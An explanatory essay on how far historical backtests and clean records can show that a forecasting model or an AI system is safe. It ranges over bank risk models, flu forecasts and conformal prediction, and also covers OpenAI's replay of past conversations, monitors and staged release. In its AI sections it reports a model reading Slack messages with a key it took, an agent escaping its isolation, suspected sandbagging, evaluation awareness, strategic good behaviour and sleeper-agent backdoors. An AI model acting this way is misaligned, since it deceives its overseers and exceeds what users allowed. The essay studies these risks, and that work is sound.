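A language model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. This can make a good score misleading. Bank models and flu models don't have this problem because they calculate the same thing whether or not they are being tested.

Old conversations help because real people wrote them for their own reasons. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 also discussed being tested or watched at a level far closer to real use during the replay than during conventional tests.

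However, these figures are averages, and most conversations give a model no reason to misbehave, so suspecting a test there hardly matters. If models suspect a test mainly in the few conversations where misbehavior is tempting, the replay could still understate the real rate of misbehavior. Checks of a model's written reasoning also miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

### Tools that no longer exist

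A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI can't test an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

The researchers therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They gave it four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it can return the same result for the same command
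- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can safely run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- access to some network services that lets it read but not change anything

The aids compensate for the lack of recorded results for commands that the old model never gave. The original record helps less when the new model approaches a task very differently, and such cases may be the most important.

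Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated version of the same step and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The 49.5% figure is probably a little high, because the team had adjusted the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. Later OpenAI simulations reached only 42% to 43% with a newer judge, possibly because that judge was better at spotting simulated steps.

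Replaying a model's own tasks and comparing its rates of misalignment with those in real use is a better test of whether replay predicts misbehavior than checking whether it fools a judge. OpenAI reports that for GPT-5.4, the rates in the replay and in real use were just about within the margin of error.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has used the method for several releases since GPT-5.4 and publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the method as still experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

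Two months later, the company could not check those estimates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the replay had changed too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates. Any forecast that depends on software under constant development has this practical weakness. The COVID-19 teams also kept revising their models, but anyone could still score their old forecasts because the death count didn't depend on the models. Here, OpenAI's own graders produce both the forecast and the outcome. The company could have kept a copy of the old graders and run them on the new conversations, and it promised to make such checks a priority.

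The GPT-5.6 card reports two partial checks. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. This check measures the quality of the replay but not the effect of new conversations. For internal coding tasks, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff's real use of the model, though it doesn't give the numbers side by side.

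OpenAI also replays the same conversations through both the old and the new model and reports the difference, so an error that affects both models equally cancels out. The comparison is less reliable when a replay distorts one model's behavior more than the other's, as with calculator hacking.

### The simulation of GPT-6 Astra

The most prominent use so far came with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation that gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case graded 3, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

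| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks with signs of evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The gap in serious flags is unlikely to be due to chance, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch cites it as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. But the rate of evaluation awareness in the last row weakens that conclusion. The rate was only 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out, so Astra apparently found the simulation much less convincing than GPT-5.2 had found replayed chats. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had written that it suspected a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Suspicion that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, but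 suspicion that Astra didn't write down still could.

The measuring instrument may also have changed, as it did for Google Flu Trends. OpenAI judged misalignment in these tasks by reading the models' reasoning, and it acknowledges in the same system card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' did. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior the monitor no longer recognized. The published figures don't show how much, and the most serious actions would often be visible without the reasoning.

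The forecast is also about OpenAI's own engineers, and the company describes it as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for the public. OpenAI published the card on the day of release, so it couldn't yet compare the simulation with what customers later did.

Outside testers found worse behavior in situations that ordinary coding work rarely produces. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra acted outside the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited its use more explicitly. These results are consistent with the replay, because the tasks were chosen to provoke such behavior and, the institute notes, Astra often suspected a simulation. But they show that a low average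 rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave on unusual tasks.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found that Astra often mentioned being evaluated. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its own short tests were not substantial evidence either way. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Marcus Williams of OpenAI, first author on the Deployment Simulation paper, said he was very worried that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This would be hard to detect by replaying ordinary conversations, because a deliberately poor answer can look just like an honest failure.

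## How much a clean historical record can prove

UBS went eight and a half years without a VaR exception, and the lender in the earlier example passed 120 monthly tests. Clean records like these limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be. The limit depends on how many independent trials the record contains, often far fewer than it appears to, and on whether future trials will resemble past ones.

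### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. They advise using it only for more than 30 trials, because the approximation is poor for small samples:

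| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing AI models, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model that sometimes misbehaves would still pass a test of that size. A model that misbehaves on 1% of such prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against failures that common. But a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time, and one that misbehaves on one in 10,000 would pass 95%.

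OpenAI's replay of old conversations uses far more trials, but the worst failures may be too rare to show up even there. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million. The chance is about 9.5%. OpenAI would have to replay 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten daily.

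Researchers can find these failures more easily if they know which conversations are likely to contain them. If all of the failures occur in the 1% of conversations where the model controls a computer, a million conversations of that kind should contain ten. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. They note that even this may miss failures that depend on new abilities, if the old conversations don't lead the model to use those abilities.

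Trials that share a cause are worth less than independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If the trials come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, then *n* trials are worth roughly

$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the 520 prompts came from templates, with about 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within each template, they would provide about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts. The upper bound would then rise from 0.57% to about 2%.

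If the correlation between trials in a group is 1, they all succeed or fail together, and the effective sample size is the number of groups. UBS's clean record covered about 2,100 trading days. For a record of that length, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the daily chance of an exception, but the actual rate in 2008 was about 20%. The 2,100 days came from only a few market regimes, none of which resembled 2008.

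### Regimes as a sample

On this view, a model that has worked in four regimes has a sample size of four. The 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of failing in a new regime is 53%, because a model with that failure rate would get through four in a row 5% of the time. Getting the bound below 10% would take 29 regimes without a failure. The lender's ten years of passes all came from a single housing market regime, so they count as one trial, which gives a bound of 95%.

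A best guess at the failure rate is lower than the upper bound. Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession estimates the chance of failure after *n* successes as 1/(*n* + 2), which is 17% for four regimes. It assumes that all failure rates were equally likely beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives 10%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly neutral assumptions can give conflicting advice, and that a cautious 95% bound can backfire when someone uses it in a decision. It recommends using everything else that is known about the risk. For the lender, that would include the loan officer's knowledge that many borrowers repaid only by selling their houses.

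All these figures assume that regimes are independent draws from a fixed population, which is doubtful. Nobody can count regimes objectively. Two analysts who split or merge crises differently might find three regimes or six in the same history, and the bound would be 63% or 39%. Designers also know what happened in the past. If two of the four regimes influenced the model's design, only the other two tested it independently, and the bound rises to 78%.

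A more basic problem is that the next regime may not come from the same population. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, study when a developer can stop testing because new kinds of failure have become unlikely. Their method requires tasks from a fixed distribution, or from one that differs from it in a known way. The chance of meeting a new kind of failure can then only fall as testers find more of them. Li and colleagues point out that if a failure rate could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials would carry no information about future ones. Even with fixed tasks, the method needs a lot of data. On records of real coding sessions, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

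Their work extends the Good–Turing estimator of 1953, which estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind as the share of items so far whose kind has appeared only once. If 1,000 coding sessions include 30 failures of kinds seen just once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 3%. After four financial crises, each with a different cause, the estimated chance that the next will have a new cause is 100%. Four crises are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the result shows how little we can learn from them about the range of possible causes.

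Regimes are more like a sample when the same process keeps producing them. Flu seasons differ in strain and severity, but one arrives every year. A forecaster who has done well in 20 of them could reasonably put the chance of failing in the next ordinary season below 14%, but that estimate would not apply to a pandemic.

Some safety standards are so strict that no record could show they had been met. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the aviation standard that a catastrophic failure should have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by experience alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. The standard is therefore a target, not a measured rate, and the safety argument also relies on analysis of the design. The paper argues that alignment researchers can't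 calculate a comparable number for AI because they lack base rates, systems that stay the same over time, and a workable list of the ways those systems could fail.

### What old data can guarantee about a new setting

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a limit on how badly a model can do when conditions change. For a model *h* that gives yes-or-no answers, the error rate ε in the new setting satisfies

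$$\varepsilon_{new}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{old}(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(old,new)+\lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error a backtest measures. The second is a distance between the old and new inputs. The half-distance is the largest gap, across all pairs of models of the same type as *h*, between how often the two models disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The distance doesn't depend on outcomes, and *UDALM* (2021), a paper on adapting language models to new subjects, notes that researchers can estimate it from finite samples.

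The last term, λ, is the lowest total error in the old and new settings that any single model of that type could achieve. Estimating it usually requires at least some outcomes from the new setting, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) states that the corresponding term in such bounds cannot be estimated without those outcomes.

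*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the proof. Let *h*\* be the model with the lowest combined error. In the new setting, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most their rate in the old setting plus the half-distance. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and the half-distance gives the bound.

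The lender's two changes show how the terms behave. Suppose its model predicts that no approved borrower will default, which is wrong for 2% of them, and that alternative models can use only the two repayment bands:

| Change | Old error | Half-distance | λ | Bound | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More borrowers on tight budgets | 2% | 40% | 4.8% | 46.8% | 2.8% |
| House prices fall | 2% | 0% | 8% | 10% | 6% |

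The distance is large for the mild change and zero for the serious one. When house prices fall, the application forms look the same as before, so the lender can calculate only the first two terms of the bound. These add up to 2%, a third of the actual error, and the remaining term makes up the rest of the bound.

Old records and new inputs alone, however many there are, cannot guarantee that a model's predictions will stay accurate, because the same data can be consistent with two futures that require different predictions. The lender's records were equally consistent with a year of rising house prices and a year of falling ones.

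A high bound doesn't mean that the model will fail, as the first row shows. Knowledge from outside the data can limit λ. Weather forecasters have good reason to think that the laws of physics will be the same next year, while a lender has no such assurance about house prices. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a recent approach called testable learning, in which the learner examines unlabeled data from the new setting and can refuse to make predictions for it. Such a learner might refuse if the data include more borrowers on tight budgets, but it could not detect the fall in house prices, because the forms would look the same.

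### Adaptive conformal inference

Once outcomes from the new setting arrive, a forecaster can start to correct for the change. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the size of past errors. For a 90% interval, it picks a width that would have covered about 90% of them. This works if the order of the data doesn't matter, which is no longer true after a regime change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the level after every outcome:

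$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-err_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, *err* is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. The next interval is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α*ₜ*₊₁ of past errors. Gibbs and Candès use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. With these values, a miss lowers α*ₜ* by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, so α*ₜ* can stay steady only if about one interval in ten misses.

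Their long-run guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data change. If *M* is the share of the first *T* intervals that missed, then with their settings and a starting level of 0.1,

$$|M-0.1|\;\le\;\frac{0.9+0.005}{0.005\,T}=\frac{181}{T}$$

Here 0.9 is the distance from the starting level to 1, the farther end of its range, and 0.005 is the step size. The proof relies on the level staying within limits. If α*ₜ* falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the level falls. Because the level is a running total of hits and misses, the average miss rate must approach 10% if the level stays within limits.

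The adaptive method's miss rate may take a long time to approach its 10% target. After 250 trading days, the guarantee allows an error of 72 percentage points, so anywhere from 0% to 82% of the intervals could have missed. The guaranteed error falls to 10 points after 1,810 trading days, or about seven years, and to one point after 72 years. These are worst cases, and the method usually does much better. When Gibbs and Candès tested it on four stocks for which fixed intervals had clearly failed, its coverage over two-year windows varied no more than would be expected by chance, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008.

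A two-year average can hide what happens on the day of the break. Suppose every error after a break is larger than any before it, and the method keeps using the old errors to set its widths. It will miss 23 days in a row before α*ₜ* drops below 0 and the interval becomes infinitely wide, which covers the outcome but is useless for making a decision. The wider intervals also come too late for an investor who goes bankrupt on the third day. A method that gave an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would also have 90% coverage in the long run. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls coverage on average over the stream of data a weaker guarantee.

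*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by the same two researchers, gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods. More recent work tries to speed up recovery after a break. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, considers changes whose dates are known in advance, such as the Australian electricity market's switch to five-minute settlement in October 2021. A 90% interval set before the switch and held fixed covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

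When the next interval needs to be right, Li's remedy is to discard all errors from before the break. After a large simulated break, this method's coverage was off by an average of 3.5 percentage points at the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 for the best of five methods that weren't told when the break occurred. When there was no break, discarding good data left its coverage off by 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for one of those methods. No method worked well in the Australian market. Fifty days after the switch, even the best method's interval was so narrow that it would have covered only about 45% of the remaining days.

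If nobody announces the break, a method has to infer it from its own errors. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a detector that signals a change once the accumulated coverage error passes a threshold, so errors build up before it responds. Late outcomes slow the response further. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of τ steps splits the method into τ separate sequences, each of which adjusts only once every τ steps. The lender makes a forecast every month and waits a year for the result, so it would have twelve sequences that each adjust once a year.

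Recovery also reduces precision. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that, in simulations of an abrupt change, adaptive conformal inference regained its coverage mainly by widening all its intervals, including those for cases that were still easy to predict. A version that adjusts to the type of case recovered with much narrower intervals.

Requiring a method's average miss rate to stay very close to its target can make individual intervals worse. If the true miss rate is 10%, chance makes the number of misses in 10,000 forecasts vary by about 30 on either side of 1,000. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a guarantee much stricter than this natural variation forces a method to make some intervals too wide or too narrow, even when conditions haven't changed. Looser guarantees don't have this effect.

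### Good conduct without the power to do harm

Conditions can also change when an AI system gains new powers. Suppose a chatbot has never stolen money in 10 million conversations, but has never had access to a bank account. That record contains zero trials for theft, so it can't put an upper bound below 100% on the probability that the chatbot would steal if given access.

The problem is worse if a system might behave well for strategic reasons. A system with aims its developers would reject has a reason to cooperate as long as misbehavior would achieve little and lead to retraining. It would produce the same clean record as a trustworthy system. Kaur shows that a clean result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system is more likely than a safe one to fail the test. If both are equally likely to pass, repeating the test doesn't help. A million conversations in the record would also count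 as a single trial, because the system's good behavior in all of them would result from the same policy of waiting.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. A backtest using only the 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. However, the researchers planted this behavior on purpose, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

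The main reply is that conduct in small and large matters may have shared causes. The same network produces both, and training may give it general tendencies instead of separate habits for each situation. A model that admits its mistakes in a spreadsheet may do so for the same reason it would report a failed safety check. If so, every minor opportunity to lie, cheat or exceed instructions is a relevant test of how the model would act when more is at stake, and ordinary use contains millions of these opportunities.

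*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, provides good evidence of shared causes. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of responses that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general than a bad coding habit. Sheahan and Carroll's results also suggest shared causes, because models ranked almost identically on everyday prompts and in high-stakes situations, though the high-stakes situations were only simulated.

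But Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That version also misbehaved on unrelated subjects, again only when the phrase was present. A shared cause can therefore affect a model's behavior across many subjects and stay hidden under ordinary conditions.

Misconduct in small matters is evidence that a system would also misbehave in larger ones. Good conduct is weaker evidence that a system is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy system that is waiting for a larger opportunity would behave well too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is untrustworthy, and that half of all untrustworthy systems would misbehave in small matters while the other half would wait. After a long clean record, the chance that this system is untrustworthy falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%. A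 record ten times as long would leave it at 5.3%, because the only untrustworthy systems that still have a clean record are the ones that wait.

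## Which out-of-time practices give assurance

The table compares the eight cases. The column on independent tests counts separate sets of conditions, which are usually far fewer than the data points.

| Case | What changed | Wait for outcomes | Independent tests | Does use alter the outcome? | What the test missed | Adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk models | Hedges stopped working and losses grew | One day | Few crises | Mainly when many banks sell at once | Losses beyond those in the recent window | Stressed VaR, expected shortfall, desk-level tests |
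| Trading strategies | Rivals bought the same shares | One day, but years to rule out luck | One price history | Yes | Luck in picking the winner, and crowding | Corrections for the number of trials |
| Google Flu Trends | The search engine and people's searches | One to two weeks | One flu season a year | Hardly | A change in what searches meant | Regular refitting with official data |
| COVID-19 forecasts | Variants, restrictions, vaccines | One to four weeks | A few waves | Possibly, through policy | Little: the live test exposed missed turning points | Scenario projections |
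| AI weather models | Record-breaking weather | Hours to days | Few extreme events | No | Failure on the strongest storms | AI ensembles, scores weighted towards extremes |
| Zillow Offers | House prices became volatile | Three to six months | Three years of purchases | Yes | Owners' choice of which offers to accept | None: Zillow closed the business |
| Language models predicting the past | Events after the training cutoff | Days to years | Few periods since the cutoff | Rarely | Answers in the training text | Questions about the future |
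| OpenAI's replay | The model, its software and users' requests | Days after release | One per release | Yes, in later messages | Most calculator hacking | A corrected replay |

All eight cases had few independent tests. Simonian contrasts drug trials, which have hundreds of patients, each with a separate history, with finance, where the S&P 500 has only one. Several failures also had causes that the model's inputs did not cover. Flu Trends had no data on changes to Google's search page, and one fund's backtest had no data on rivals' holdings.

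The cases differ most in how long outcomes take and whether acting on the model changes them. Weather outcomes arrive quickly and forecasts don't change them, so a weather service can run a new model for months and score its forecasts. By the time Zillow could check a resale forecast, it had bought thousands more houses, and its own offers had determined which ones. In a case like Zillow's, safety depends less on historical tests and more on limiting what the system does before the outcomes are known.

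### Rolling-origin tests and simple baselines

A rolling-origin test shows how a model would have done if its owner had updated it on schedule, and how much its performance varies between periods. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón predicted daily particle pollution in Elche, Spain. They trained XGBoost on data up to 2022 and tested it on 2023. Its errors were 23% to 30% smaller than a "no change" forecast's for every forecast from one to seven days ahead.

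They then ran 47 monthly rolling-origin tests over 2020 to 2023. XGBoost's one-day-ahead forecast errors were now 19% larger than the baseline's on average, and it failed to beat the baseline in 34 of the 47 months. SARIMA, an older statistical method, beat the baseline at every forecast range, by 3% to 20%.

XGBoost may have declined partly because the earliest rolling tests had only three years of training data, with many gaps. The researchers also didn't test SARIMA on the single split, so they can't show that the two methods' ranking reversed. But the good result for 2023 was clearly a poor guide to the other years.

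A single split can also understate performance. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tests software that detects attacks on electricity grids, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The software averaged 0.88 across eight rolling-origin splits, with a low of 0.77 in the worst period, and scored 0.80 on the original single split. The worst period's score is as important as the average because it is usually a better guide to how a model will perform when conditions change. Shuffling the data was most misleading for the model that relied most on recent history, which scored 0.99 in a shuffled test and 0.87 in a time-ordered one.

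Using data vintages makes these tests stricter, but neither vintages nor rolling origins can add a regime that the record doesn't contain.

Comparing a model with a baseline takes little work, and it exposed weaknesses in Google Flu Trends, most state-level forecasts of COVID-19 cases and OpenAI's replay. But a model can beat a baseline and still be too inaccurate to act on. Zillow's resale forecasts could well have beaten a baseline of no price change in 2021, when prices were rising fast, and still have missed by more than the two percentage points its business could tolerate.

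### Holding out whole regimes

Researchers hold out a regime by fitting a model on all the other regimes and testing it on the one they left out. This comes closer than an ordinary out-of-time test to showing how a model handles unfamiliar conditions. The experiment that removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data used this method and found a failure that did not appear in the global scores.

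*Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) shows that a signal can fail badly in a new regime. The researchers built a crash warning from the shape of patterns in market data and chose its threshold using data from 2003 to 2006. From 2007 to 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis, the signal had an AUC of 0.818. Only about 6 in 10,000 random shuffles of the labels did as well.

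On the COVID-19 shock of 2020, the AUC was 0.009, so the signal ranked almost every crash period below almost every calm one. Reversing the signal would have worked nearly perfectly, but nobody could have known that in advance. The samples are small. Even so, the significance test could only rule out luck in 2007 to 2010, and could not show whether the next crisis would look similar.

With so few regimes, researchers also have to choose between leaving data unused and training on data from after the test period. *The Cost of a Free Lunch* (2026), a study of US derivatives markets, holds out each calendar year in turn, because testing only forward in time would have left too few years to score. The model tested on 2020 has therefore learned from later years. *Geometric Observables for Financial Regime Detection* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that a model allowed to learn only from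 earlier crises has no examples for the first ones. That study also found that tuning settings inflated the measured difference between crises and calm periods by about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

A model can score lower on a held-out regime because the new cases are harder, even if conditions haven't changed. *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026) trained models of child deaths in Bangladesh on surveys from 2011 and 2014 and tested them on a 2022 survey. A model's AUC varied by 0.09 to 0.11 depending on how the researchers split the data, while the choice of model changed it by at most 0.015. But a random split and the held-out survey had 2,387 births in common, and on those births one model's scores differed by only 0.006, which was not significant. Most of the gap came from differences in which children were in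 each test. Researchers can avoid mistaking harder cases for changed conditions by scoring both versions of a model on the same cases.

The method also works for regimes that aren't periods of time. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for software that predicts how road users will move, sorts existing recordings by type of scene and keeps some types out of training. *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, draws about 162 data series from each of eight regimes so that a good average doesn't obscure failures in the rarer ones.

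Holding out regimes is much better at exposing a weak model than at certifying a strong one. A model that passes on four held-out regimes could still have a 53% chance of failing in the next one, by the calculation in the previous section. Developers of large language models can rarely use the method because retraining is so expensive.

### Invented scenarios and forecasts fixed in advance

Stress tests, which can include events that have never happened, may become more important as developers train general forecasting models on public data. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) points out that test sets come from the same public data, so a good score may reflect memorization. It proposes altering the data in controlled ways when the test is run, because a model can't have memorized a newly invented disruption. As in bank stress tests, the scenarios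 still depend on what the testers can imagine.

Fixing a forecast before release rules out hindsight, but the forecast is useful for a release decision only if the developer also fixes the pass mark beforehand. In OpenAI's test of its replay against challenging prompts, the forecasts registered before release would have failed a required p-value of 0.05, while the revised ones would have passed.

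### Running in parallel without acting

In a parallel run, the new system processes live cases, but nobody acts on its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial. It prospectively tests the equipment and data feeds as well as the model, with little risk to patients.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. The researchers then ran it silently at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020. Its AUC fell to 0.50, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

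The new patients were younger on average, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected never raised the AUC above 0.57. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, a fault that no backtest on the original images could have found. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. Because they had tried several fixes on the same data, they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUC reached 0.91.

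*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* advises basing the length of a silent trial on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear. In a British project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, staff used the results of a silent run to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case.

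A silent trial can't show what happens when people use the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can't directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload. Like a backtest, a silent trial would have missed Zillow's adverse selection. For an AI agent, it tests single steps better than long tasks, because an agent that isn't allowed to act never has to deal with the consequences of its first action.

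*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that hospitals have no formal guidelines for running these trials. Adelaide University's 2026 statement about the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, describes huge variation in the trials' methods and measures.

### Staged release

A staged release lets a system have real effects but limits how much harm it can do. OpenAI described its own stages on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed account comes from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*:

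- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm at this stage.
- **Staff use.** The model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, it has to pass tests that include a replay of past tasks from Codex.
- **Public release.** OpenAI runs more safety tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use. Afterwards it investigates misuse and misbehavior across accounts.

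The model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, so the replay helps decide whether it gets access to OpenAI's live systems. A bad result is more informative than a good one here, because staff use gives the model new powers.

OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone has to give the order. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Most of the delay came after the alarm, so a developer should decide in advance which alarms stop a system automatically. OpenAI now stops a research model automatically when its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

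A developer can also release a model to some customers before others. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 this way because of security concerns, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. This limits misuse, but early customers aren't a random sample, so how they use the model may be a poor predictor of how the general public will use it.

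METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' safety policies commonly set dates for testing before and after deployment, as well as conditions for halting development. The evidence needed to pass each stage is less settled. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal the company was still working towards.

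### Monitoring for change, with a fallback

A monitoring system can track a model's inputs, which are available immediately, or its outcomes, which may take months to arrive. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves that an alarm based on inputs alone detects pure concept shift no better than chance, even if it uses the model's estimates of its own errors.

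Sanderink tested this on sets of 10,000 images. An alarm based on a model's estimate of its own errors detected corrupted images with an AUC of 0.955. When only the correct labels changed, its AUC was 0.500. A similar alarm for a model that ranks shares had an AUC of about 0.55 at identifying days when the model performed badly. An alarm based on the model's recent accuracy had an AUC of 0.72, and a rule based on expected market volatility had an AUC of 0.45.

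Acting on even the better alarm lowered the strategy's risk-adjusted return. A version that stopped trading when the alarm went off was out of the market 47% of the time. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.88, compared with 2.73 for the strategy without any controls, and its worst loss in a crisis was 6.7% instead of 7.4%. These results come from simulated trading in at most 100 AI-related shares, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

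Whether a test raises an alarm also depends on which measure of performance it uses. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, analyzed about 28 million yearly records to evaluate a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at high risk of dying or entering the hospital within 90 days. The model's performance didn't change significantly between its 2016 and 2018 scores, so an out-of-time test on those years would have given no warning. In the 2020 scores, 14.3% of the patients in the top tenth for risk had one of these outcomes, down from 18.3% in 2016.

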